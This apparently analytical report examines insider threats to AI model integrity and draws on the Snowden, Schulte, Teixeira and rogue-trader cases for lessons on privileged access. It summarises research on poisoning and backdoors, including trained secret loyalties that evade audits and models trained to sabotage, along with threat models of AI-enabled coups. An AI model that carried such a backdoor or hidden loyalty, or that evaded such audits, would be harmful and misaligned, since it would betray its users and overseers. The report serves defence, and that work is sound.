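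AI models may change who is hard to replace. Anthropic says in its filing, as quoted by Nolan, that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees self-improving AI as the core of the company's business plan. If a model can explain and repair the training code, Ana's departure matters less. But the company would depend more on the people who can judge whether the model's repairs are correct, and they could be an even smaller group.

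### How dependence turns into access

Ana can end up with unlimited access without anyone deciding she should have it. She wrote the training code, so colleagues call her when it fails at night. Thousands of chips would sit idle for hours if she had to ask for permission each time, so the company gives her permanent write access. Sometimes the cause is in the data or the checkpoint store, and she gets access to those too. Because she repairs everything quickly, nobody else learns how. A year later, a security reviewer asks whether she still needs all these permissions, and her manager truthfully answers that the next run could fail without them.

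Ana's expertise also weakens approval. The company might require a colleague to approve every change to the training code, but a colleague who doesn't understand the code can only ask Ana whether the change is safe. The record then shows two names even though only Ana judged the change. This is a more serious problem for integrity than the permissions, because separation of duties needs a second person who can recognise a bad change.

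An expert can make this worse without lying. To protect their work from competitors, some of the laser builders answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth." A researcher who wants to keep a strong position inside a company could do the same, and a manager would have trouble telling whether the researcher was withholding information or just busy.

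People often leave AI companies, and the evidence mostly supports the view that the companies recover over a year or more and that nobody is indispensable. OpenAI is the clearest case. Even volunteer projects survived 41% of the time after losing all their main developers, and unlike large AI companies, they couldn't pay for replacements.

However, access decisions usually concern this week's training run. If the run stops and only Ana can restart it, being able to replace her in six months is little help. The recovery of companies does show that they are able to prepare. A company that could recover from Ana's resignation could also spare her for a few weeks to train someone else, and it is in a better position to insist on this before a run starts than in the middle of one.

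### What documentation and deputies can pass on

Documentation works well for anything the expert knows to be important: settings, procedures, past failures and the reasons for decisions. Some judgement can also be written into code. The K2-Horizon team's restart program, for example, means an engineer no longer has to watch the loss and decide when to go back to a checkpoint. Documentation fails when the expert doesn't realise that a detail matters, as with the position of the capacitor. Collins describes a later article on building a TEA laser that was unusually thorough, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory that used it still began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances.

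Working in pairs can pass on more, because the learner also sees what the expert does but wouldn't think to mention. It takes repetition. Many British laboratories failed to build a working laser after visiting a laboratory that had succeeded, and had to go back or telephone again. On a training team, Ben should therefore sit with Ana through several real failures and then repair one while she watches. A demonstration on a healthy system would teach him much less.

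A deputy is useful only if they have done the job. If Ben has read Ana's notes but never restarted a run, the company doesn't know whether he can. The simplest way to find out is to have him handle the failures for two weeks while Ana is off duty, and one benefit of rotation is that it provides this check. If he has to phone her with a question, the notes left out the answer.

Nuclear laboratories have tried to replace tacit knowledge. In 2005 the head of the US nuclear security agency said that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding "could all be carried in one bus", according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. After the United States stopped nuclear tests, Los Alamos set up a three-year course for new designers and brought back a former head of weapons design to teach. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear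 Weapon Works* describes how new supercomputers and experiments also helped the laboratories train a new generation. Even so, senior managers there said that the reliability of the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement.

An expert's ability to choose which idea to try next is probably harder still to hand over. The dead scientists' closest collaborators seem to have published perhaps 6% more without them, though this estimate is imprecise and the increase made up for only part of their loss. A good deputy can probably keep Ana's training code running even if they couldn't invent its replacement. Relying on an expert for ideas is less of a security problem, because they don't need permission to change the released model on their own to have ideas.

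Teaching takes time from the people who have the least to spare. One inventor of the TEA laser said that invitations to lecture and attend conferences had halted his development programme for a year. A company racing competitors will be tempted to keep postponing the teaching until after the next release.

Having deputies also conflicts with secrecy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation so that fewer people have complete knowledge, but every good deputy adds another person who does. The company can limit this by giving each deputy one part of the system, so that Ben learns the training code and Dina learns the reward code. This still adds some risk of theft, but without Ben nobody could tell whether Ana's changes to the training code were safe.

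## What could one person with access to every stage do that a specialist could not?

Suppose Ben, who maintains the reward code on the imaginary training team, wants the next model to favour a friend's company. He can change what earns the model a reward, but Ana may notice the change when she starts the run, Chen and Dina will test the finished model, and somebody else will decide whether to release it. They could catch the problem without suspecting Ben. Chen, for example, only has to notice that the model recommends one company oddly often and ask why.

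A research lead who works at every stage faces the same checks as a specialist but can influence each of them. Suppose that data review, evaluation and the release decision each have an even chance of catching a harmful change, independently of the others. A specialist who controls none of these checks would get the change past all three one time in eight. Someone who controls two would succeed half the time, and someone who controls all three would always succeed. These odds are invented, and a specialist would probably succeed more often than one time in eight because real reviewers share some blind spots. Adding a fourth check would not stop someone who controlled that one too.

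### How the checks fail

A trusted lead could weaken the checks on a model without switching any of them off. If the lead vouches for a dataset, colleagues may read it quickly or not at all. The lead may also choose the tests, and when a test turns up something strange, everyone asks the lead to explain it. The release committee then reads a summary that the lead wrote.

Colleagues will often accept a lead's explanation for a strange result, because such results are common and most have innocent causes. For example, the Soofi S model got a very low maths score because of a problem with the testing program. A lead who falsely blamed the testing program for an awkward result would sound just like that model's honest developers.

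A specialist also loses control of a change once the model moves to the next stage, where further training may weaken or erase it. Someone who also works on the later stages can check whether the change survived. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) raises the possibility that someone could split a change between pretraining and post-training so that each part looks harmless alone. Reviewers at both stages could then do their jobs well and still miss it. Somebody other than the lead would need to read the data from both stages to catch it, so wide read access can also help defenders.

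Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the company test its data filter by planting samples it knows to be malicious and seeing whether the filter removes them. This should reveal a filter that someone has weakened, as long as that person doesn't know which samples were planted.

### Seniority and hands-on access

Banerjee and Aarne rate an attack on a model's integrity by an insider as moderately likely, and one by a foreign state as more likely. The two overlap because a state can recruit an employee. They think executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that are supposed to check them. But they also warn about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with the data, training code and weights and attract less attention.

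An executive who no longer writes code would need an engineer's help to tamper with a model, and the engineer could refuse or tell someone. A junior engineer could make the change alone but would have to get it past reviewers with more authority. A research lead may have both the technical access and the authority, and so may not need an accomplice or a reviewer's approval.

Dividing up the work doesn't fully solve this. Banerjee and Aarne recommend giving separate teams different parts of the data filter, so that no ordinary insider understands all of it, but they concede that this concentrates power among the few people who do understand the whole filter. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

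### How much data a hidden change needs

The best-known evidence that a hidden change can be small is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), for which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes. The planted documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text came to about 420,000 tokens, more than Banerjee and Aarne assumed, but only 0.00016% of what the largest models trained on.

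The researchers got a similar result in post-training, where an insider is more likely to have access that outsiders lack. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Producing gibberish is about the simplest hidden behaviour, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a further experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. So 250 documents is a good estimate for a crude backdoor in a fairly small model before post-training, but we don't know the number for a frontier model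 at release.

A secret loyalty seems to need much more training data than a simple backdoor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and hardly ever in the others. This took about 60,000 training conversations, whereas a simple backdoor in the same kind of model worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

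The difference matters for who could do it. An employee with write access might slip 250 documents into a large collection without anyone asking about them. A file of 60,000 conversations is a dataset that a colleague would expect to see described, reviewed and approved. Someone attempting the more ambitious change therefore gains more from also having influence over the review. (Better methods may reduce the number of examples needed.)

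### What auditors can find

Once the change is in the model, whether auditors find it depends heavily on what they can see and already know. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an exercise in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective and others tried to discover it. Lamerton and Roger report that examining a model's internal workings can reveal such objectives, but that asking the model directly did not work under realistic conditions.

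Lamerton and Roger's auditors could only converse with the model or prompt it in unusual ways. They used five standard techniques, with 30 attempts each. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew which circumstances would trigger it. When they knew who benefited, the best technique exposed the loyalty in only 17% of attempts. The best result was 3% for models trained on a mixture with a smaller share of planted data.

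Reading the training data worked better. A cheap AI model, acting as a monitor, read 100 random conversations from each dataset and scored how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was planted, the monitor gave seven conversations the highest score, and five of them were planted. When one in 32 was planted, it gave three the highest score, and one of them was planted. A sample of 100 would contain only about three planted conversations in that case, so the monitor probably missed most of them. But finding one is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks, like the one that defeated an AI judge, may evade this kind of monitoring.

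A lead who decides what the auditors may see could leave them with only the finished model, which gives them the least chance of finding anything. A company can prevent this by having someone else decide the auditors' access before training starts.

Even a positive result can be hard to interpret. When auditors knew both who benefited and what triggered the behaviour, they elicited it in 40 to 50% of their automated conversations with the trained models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had trained it to be loyal, because the questions were so extreme. A lead could dismiss a true positive by pointing to false positives like these. To tell them apart, the auditors would need to run the same questions on an unaltered model, with the beneficiary's name changed.

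In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published a more encouraging test of the company's pre-release model audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to say which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

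The automated auditor by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them into averages and a summary. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A release committee that read only the summary would probably have missed both.

These saboteur models had not learned to hide, so the test doesn't show how Bowman would do against one that had. The test also depended on an honest auditor. If the person reading the transcripts had also trained the saboteurs, the company would have needed a second reader.

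The tools that monitor a model after release also need protection from insiders. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 malicious training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens conversations for dangerous content. Someone who can alter both the main model and its classifier could weaken the model's own safeguards as well as the final check on its conversations.

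### Insiders and seizures of power

The fear that insiders could use a model to take over a country is greater than the fear that they would tamper with it to favour a friend's company, which would be a fairly ordinary fraud. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the argument about coups in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone planning a coup normally needs supporters, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, a leader could replace them with systems that obeyed only the leader.

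Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. Heads of government or military commanders could openly replace staff with loyal AI. Leaders of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. A few officials could also keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, develop weapons and break into computer systems. Access to every stage of training matters most for secret loyalties, because someone has to build the loyalty into the system and get it past the tests. Keeping the most powerful AI from others requires only control over who may use it.

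Banerjee's essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) sets out three conditions for a secret loyalty to be this dangerous. The attacker must be able to train the loyalty they intend, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and used in the right places, to act on it. Banerjee thinks the first condition is met or nearly met and the second is the least certain. He expects the third to hold once AI can do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors. AI may reach that point soon, since Anthropic says its models do more and more of its research.

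I would give that route more weight than the robots, because a model that helps train its successor is already running inside the company.

A robot coup would also have to get past armies, which do their own testing and can buy from several suppliers. Banerjee himself thinks AI control of physical forces may take a long time.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are still easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, also presents the threat as manageable, because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary whom defenders can test for. Several of these defenders' advantages are weaker when the attacker is a senior insider.

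Banerjee estimates that about 25 people are high-priority suspects as beneficiaries, including company chiefs and senior officials of hostile states. Including all the technical insiders raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors must also guess which circumstances trigger the loyalty. If they tried 100 possible circumstances for each person and ran 20 automated audits of each combination, as Lamerton and Roger did, they would need 50,000 audits for the 25 main suspects and 4 million for 2,000 people. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of brute-force search too expensive, so auditors would have to start with the most likely combinations.

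Banerjee expects that training a dangerous loyalty will be too hard for one researcher alone, so the attacker will ask an AI system to do most of the work. This gives the company another advantage, because the requests will be in ordinary language that it can monitor, and it is a good reason to keep and read those conversations. But some researchers have legitimate reasons to make such requests, as Treutlein and colleagues did when they trained their saboteurs. Banerjee also says senior leaders can bypass monitoring.

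Defenders who know how an attacker might plant a loyalty can also do it to a test model and look for traces that would reveal a real attack. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since there may be no reliable trace to find. He is more confident that catching an attacker once has lasting value, because the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model, whereas retraining a misaligned model might produce the same problem.

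Comparing models from different companies seems the most useful of these defences against a research lead, because it doesn't rely on anyone the lead can influence. One person is unlikely to have altered the models of several companies, so a customer can ask another company's model to check the first model's work. The comparison is less useful if one company gets far ahead of the others, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not. He also doubts that companies are doing the monitoring and logging that his other defences require.

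### What has happened so far

The known cases of insider tampering are much cruder than a secret loyalty. In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern, saying the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* reports that the company also informed the intern's university. The case shows that even an intern can disrupt training, but there is no sign that this one tried to give a model new goals.

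An algorithm engineer in Beijing deleted 89 terabytes of a company's models and training data to free up server space for personal use, according to the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026). The deletion crippled the company's AI research, and a court sent the engineer to prison.

Two incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI are closer examples of someone changing what a model does for its users. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone. That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and had got around its review process.

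Both changes affected only the deployment stage, and xAI could undo them by editing the text again. Users noticed them because Grok repeated its instructions or gave bizarre answers. A similar preference trained into the weights would have been harder to find and remove.

In July 2025 users also found Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. That is plausible, but outsiders could not easily tell such an accident from a deliberate change. To settle the question, an investigator would need training records that nobody involved could have altered.

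No publicly reported case appears to involve a senior researcher secretly altering a model's goals, but this is only mildly reassuring. The incidents at ByteDance, in Beijing and at xAI were discovered because someone disrupted work or because users saw strange answers. A successful secret loyalty would not disrupt work or produce strange answers until it was used.

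## What did US intelligence agencies change for system administrators after Snowden?

There is no public case of a senior researcher secretly altering a model, so AI companies have to learn from how other organisations handled insiders with broad access. US intelligence agencies faced this problem in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of secret documents about its surveillance. Snowden was a system administrator, one of the people who keep an organisation's computers running. The Department of Defense Inspector General later estimated that he had copied about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

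### Why administrators could see so much

System administrators install software, fix faults, move files and make backups. They can do most of this without reading the files, but on many computers an account that can make any repair can also open any file. The security writer Bruce Schneier explained in *Protecting Against Leakers* that Snowden needed access to everything on many of the NSA's computers, which let him copy documents he had no need to see.

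Schneier pointed out that access doesn't have to follow rank. The crew of an armoured car can open a cash machine to fill it, but the president of the bank can't. That works because the crew's task is narrow. Administrators and research leads have broader jobs, so it's harder to predict which files they will need.

### The plan announced in 2013

In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a congressional committee that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators, a growing number of them contractors. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* reports that a few days later he announced closer tracking of what they did and a "two-man rule". This is two-person control, which defence programmes also use for nuclear weapons. In August he announced a plan to cut the number of administrators by 90% through automation.

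Cutting 90% of administrators conflicted with having them work in pairs. The cut would leave about 100 administrators, or 50 pairs if they always worked together, and each pair would have to do the work of 20 people. Software would have to take over nearly all of it. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that any administrator believed this was possible. He expected an agency with so much computing power to need thousands of administrators, some of whom would leak.

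Large cuts are possible in some organisations, though. The security chief of Unisys, an IT company, told Route Fifty that the company once found it had more than 100 administrators for its Microsoft systems and cut the number to fewer than 15. Unlike the NSA, Unisys knew both numbers. Perhaps many of the administrators had hardly used their access, which would have made it easy to take away.

### What the auditors found in 2016

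The NSA's reforms, called Secure the Net, eventually grew to 40 initiatives. In June 2015 the agency told Congress's intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked the Pentagon's inspector general to check, and auditors spent the first seven months of 2016 examining seven initiatives on privileged access. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. The auditors chose these seven initiatives because they considered them especially important for security, so the results may not hold for the other 33.

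The Department of Defense Inspector General reported the results that August in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which was secret at the time.

| Initiative | Result | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Create a new model for system administration | Effective | The NSA had sorted administrators into tiers and tied their access to assigned tasks |
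| Count the system administrators | Effective | The NSA had counted them and withdrawn privileged access from users who did not need it |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly effective | Three of the four sites had unlocked server racks |
| Require two proofs of identity from administrators | Partly effective | The requirement did not cover all high-risk administrators |
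| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effective | The monitoring did not cover all of them |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The NSA could not document a reduction, and the number later rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective | The NSA compared a count with a guess, and the number later rose |

Data transfer agents are staff who may use removable media, such as USB drives, to move data on or off a system. Journalist Marcy Wheeler, quoted in Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, noted that the two attempted reductions concerned the kinds of access Snowden had.

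The rule on machine rooms was also narrower than Alexander's announcement had suggested. Schneier took him to mean that two people would always work together when administering highly classified computers. The initiative the auditors tested covered entry to rooms, and an administrator working over the network may not need to enter one. The auditors also found too little oversight of people and equipment inside the rooms. If the racks are unlocked, one member of a pair can reach a server while the other is busy.

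Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* counts four of the seven steps as implemented, but the inspector general rated only two of those four as effective and the other two as partial. The article also describes the NSA as still behind four years after the leak, but the auditors finished about three years after it, and the public saw a censored version of their report only later.

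### How the NSA lost count

The attempt to reduce the number of privileged users went wrong from the start, because the NSA did not know how many it had before the leak. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, a figure from a spreadsheet that staff kept by hand. When the auditors asked for the spreadsheet, the NSA no longer had it.

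Between July and September 2013, the NSA withdrew privileged access from one group of users and made them apply by email to get it back. Other privileged users did not have to reapply. The agency's records listed the reduction as complete in July, when users had only just begun to reapply.

Making people reapply is a sensible way to get an accurate count. But according to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the NSA treated the count as proof that it had reduced the number of privileged users, when it should have used the count as the starting point for a reduction. The number then rose steadily as people enrolled.

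The NSA made the same mistake with data transfer agents. Its list, also kept by hand, became corrupted in the months before the leak, so officials estimated the number of agents and admitted they could not support the estimate. In January 2014 they made everyone apply again. They received fewer requests than their estimate, recorded the difference as a reduction and declared the initiative complete. The number of approved agents rose over the following year.

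Censors blacked out the totals, so outsiders can't tell how large the increases were or how close the NSA came to Alexander's 90% cut. The increases may have been justified if the agency had more systems to run. But the auditors also found that the officials who approved access lacked consistent procedures based on what the work required, so the NSA couldn't show whether it had too many privileged users.

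The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but objected to parts of the criticism. The auditors had written that officials cared more about acting than about assessing specific risks. The agency's technology director asked them to call the approach "tactical" or "reactionary" instead, because the NSA had been acting urgently to limit the danger from insiders. He also said nobody could eliminate that danger. The inspector general accepted both points but kept the wording because the NSA could still have made a proper plan.

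Urgency is a good excuse for what the NSA did in the summer of 2013, but a weaker one for what it did over the next three years. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, and officials declared some initiatives complete before writing the internal reports on them.

### Later audits of the NSA

Censors removed nearly all the findings from *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), the Pentagon inspector general's follow-up audit, but some of the recommendations are legible. The inspector general recommended that the NSA identify every device connected to its network and establish how many separately protected sections the network had and where they were. So more than four years after Snowden, the NSA still lacked a complete inventory of its network. The inspector general also recommended that the agency find a way to monitor the desktop computers on which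 it was not yet tracking user activity, and regularly test that the monitoring software was working. Eight of the ten recommendations were listed as unresolved, meaning that the NSA had not agreed to them or had not proposed an adequate response.

The NSA's inspector general kept reporting problems with two-person access. Defense One (2019) reported that the agency was still not properly using it to protect data centres and equipment rooms, and Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, listed the same shortcoming. The wording is so similar that the second report probably repeated an old finding that was still open, rather than the result of a new inspection. Even so, the NSA had apparently not fixed the problem more than eight years after Alexander announced the two-man rule.

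Congress also ordered an audit of the NSA's defences against insiders. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021), the auditors found weaknesses that increased several risks, including the removal of classified material. They made 15 recommendations but kept the details secret.

The most recent evidence concerns the NSA's information security programme as a whole, so it reveals little about administrators in particular. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), outside accountants judged the programme not effective as of 31 May 2025. They made 13 findings and blamed management for not enforcing its policies consistently, which was also the problem in 2016.

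### The CIA employee who restored his own access

The CIA had almost three years to learn from Snowden before it suffered the largest data loss in its history. Joshua Schulte developed hacking tools at the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence and for a time also administered one of the servers his colleagues used to build them. In March 2016 the CIA moved him to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. The following month he used his administrator powers to give himself control of a project he no longer worked on.

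The CIA noticed, warned Schulte and ordered that administrator privileges be transferred from the developers to another division. But before losing his privileges, he had secretly opened an administrator session on one server, and it still worked. One evening, after the other developers had left, he used it to restore his access, break into the backups and copy the entire archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files, according to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. His 40-year sentence, imposed in 2024, also covered other crimes, including offences involving child sexual abuse images.

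Schulte's crucial power was his permission to grant access. He used it to get around a decision his managers had already made, and they failed to revoke it completely even after catching him.

According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), users shared administrator passwords, and the agency did not monitor what they did on its development network. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material almost a year later. If a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The task force could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

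The development network had complied with all the CIA's requirements. The agency monitored its main office network, but individual units ran their own "mission systems" outside the central IT department's control, citing function and speed. Reviews of privileged users focused on the office network and left out the administrators of mission systems and developers with unusual access. Senator Ron Wyden obtained part of the CIA's report after prosecutors used it in court. In his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, he argued that Congress had been wrong to exempt intelligence agencies from basic federal security rules in the belief that they would do better on their own.

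The CIA kept the final versions of its tools in a better protected folder, and the task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder. Its size, several terabytes, may have helped as much as the protection did.

### What Teixeira's colleagues saw

Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Air National Guard, maintained IT systems for an intelligence unit in Massachusetts and had access to a top-secret network. He shared secrets on Discord, a chat service. According to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023), he first typed out classified documents and later posted photographs of them. Restrictions on USB drives, one of the NSA's main reforms, do not stop someone from copying a document by hand.

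Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations in wake of Discord leaks* (2023) reports the Air Force inspector general's finding that people in the leaker's unit had confused access to a system with a "need to know", meaning a valid reason to read the information on it. Ten years earlier, Snowden had used his system access to read information he had no need to know. According to Task & Purpose, the inspector general also blamed a lack of supervision during night shifts.

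Some of Teixeira's colleagues and superiors knew of as many as four questionable incidents but neither stopped him nor told anyone above the squadron, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. If colleagues would not report a junior airman, an AI researcher may find it even harder to report a research lead who decides on promotions.

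### The cost of a second person

Schneier approved of two-person control but warned that it can double personnel costs. The NSA has struggled to staff such checks in at least one other area. In 2021, the NSA Office of the Inspector General found that the agency had too few people to consistently have two of them check the rules of a targeting tool that automatically selects sites for collecting communications.

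Requiring a second person doubles labor costs only if that person watches the first the whole time. If a researcher spends two working days preparing a change and a colleague reviews it in half an hour, the review adds about 3% to the work. The review could take much longer if the colleague first has to learn unfamiliar training code, but an AI company would usually need the second person only to review particular changes.

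Schneier also argued that every organisation has to trust some people without being sure who deserves it, so he wanted to keep the number of trusted people small. He was surprised that there had not been dozens more leakers like Snowden, and took this as a sign that organisations usually handle trust well. That is reasonable, but he could count only the leakers who became known. The CIA might never have discovered Schulte's theft if WikiLeaks hadn't published the files.

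### Counting first at an AI company

The most useful lesson for AI companies is to count privileged users before trying to reduce their number, and then measure the reduction. Suppose a company guesses that 100 people can overwrite its checkpoints. It withdraws everyone's access, and 60 people regain it by reapplying. By the NSA's reasoning, the company has removed 40 people, but the original number might have been 55. The company knows only that 60 people have access now. Another count a year later would show whether access had fallen, say to 50 people, or spread to 75 despite any reduction the company had announced.

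The count should include anyone who can edit the access lists or change code that runs inside the training job. It should also cover the research cluster. A company that reviews only its email and office systems would repeat the CIA's mistake, since researchers, like the CIA's developers, have good reasons to want a fast system of their own. When someone loses a permission, the company has to close any open sessions they have.

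Counting the people with access is less useful for the most senior staff. The NSA had at least 1,000 administrators and could consider doing without most of them. An AI company may have only two or three people who work at every stage, and each may have a convincing reason to be there. The company can't cut that group by 90%, so it has to limit what each of them can do alone.

These cases also concern copying secrets, while a training lead can alter the product. Locked racks and limits on USB drives are meant to stop someone from taking data out, but a lead who changes the reward code doesn't need to do that, because the company delivers the altered model to its users. However, a company that finds a harmful change before release can still go back to an earlier checkpoint, whereas an agency can't recall a published document. That gives a second person more time to catch the change, provided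 the lead doesn't also control the checks.

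## How do banks control traders and specialists they cannot easily replace?

Because a trader can commit millions of euros in seconds, banks have other people check trades afterwards rather than approve each one beforehand. Traders work in the front office. The back office confirms each trade with the other side, settles it by paying or collecting what is due, and reconciles the bank's records with outside ones. The Association of Corporate Treasurers advises that the two offices should report to different managers. A risk department, separate from both, measures how much the bank could lose and compares this with each desk's limit.

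### How a false trade comes to light

Suppose a trader who is allowed to take only small risks secretly bets €20 million on German shares. The trader buys 100 futures worth €200,000 each, which are contracts that gain or lose value with a share index. To hide the bet, the trader records a fake sale of the same amount to another bank. The two trades seem to cancel out, so the risk department's screen shows almost no exposure.

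The back office then asks the other bank to confirm the sale, and the other bank has no record of it. If the back office misses this, the bank can still detect the invented sale from the cash payments. When the index falls by 5%, the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers of futures, demands €1 million for the loss on the real contracts. The invented sale should have gained €1 million, but nobody pays it. The risk department can also ask why a trader who appears to have no exposure needs so much cash.

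The trader can't prevent any of this by editing the bank's records, because the other bank and the clearing house keep their own. Instead, the trader has to control the back office, cancel the false trade before anyone asks about it, or persuade the people who ask. Traders at Barings, Société Générale and UBS used these methods and lost their employers enormous sums.

### The manager Barings wanted to keep

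Nick Leeson had worked in settlements and, according to Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed*, had developed and installed a back-office system himself. In 1993 he became general manager of the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old. He controlled both trading and settlement for that business. His authorised work was arbitrage, profiting from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges at little risk. But he also made large bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888.

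In August 1994, Barings's own auditors reported a "significant general risk" in letting Nick Leeson both make trades and settle them. In the same audit, quoted in The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal*, they wrote that "Barings profitability could be maintained if Nick Leeson is retained as long as possible" and warned that profits would erode faster if he left for a competitor. Because the back office lacked experienced senior staff, they also accepted that he must keep working there as well as trading.

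The audit did recommend separating responsibility for the front and back offices, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. This was the right control, but the audit also gave management two reasons to postpone it. Management reportedly replied that there was too little work to justify splitting the duties. Barings could have hired a back-office manager, since its draft accounts for 1994 set aside about £102 million for bonuses, though the worry is reasonable for a very small firm.

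Barings' London office kept sending Leeson money without fully checking what it was for. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry, says this funding reached twice the group's capital. Managers weren't surprised by the large sums because arbitrage involves very large positions. They also failed to ask how such a safe business could earn more than 60% of the group's worldwide revenue from derivatives (contracts, such as futures, whose value depends on something else).

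Barings' hidden losses were a little over £200 million at the end of 1994, when it had about £350 million of capital. Two months later they had reached £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing the positions, and the bank collapsed. The auditors had therefore given their warning while there was still time to save it.

### Kerviel's answers

Société Générale, a large French bank, had the separate departments that Barings's Singapore office lacked. Jérôme Kerviel had worked in its middle office, which records trades and carries out first checks, before he became a trader. In January 2008 the bank discovered that he had bet €49 billion on European share indices, nearly 400 times the risk limit for his whole desk. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing the positions, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the €1.5 billion he had secretly made in 2007.

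Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, identifies 947 invented trades that made Kerviel's real bets seem harmless. He gave many of them start dates weeks ahead, because the bank did not seek confirmation of such trades until a few days before they started. He cancelled each one in time and entered another. For other trades, he named one of the bank's subsidiaries as the other party, because the two companies compared their records only once a month.

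Even so, the inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. Control staff almost always followed their written procedures, which required them to resolve a discrepancy but not to verify the trader's explanation or tell a manager. Kerviel could resolve a discrepancy immediately by cancelling the trade.

The departments were also less independent than they looked. A trading assistant employed by the operations division worked for Kerviel every day and entered almost 15% of the invented trades. The inspectors left it to the courts to decide whether the assistant had knowingly helped. Kerviel's desk had no manager for over two months in early 2007, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main portfolio.

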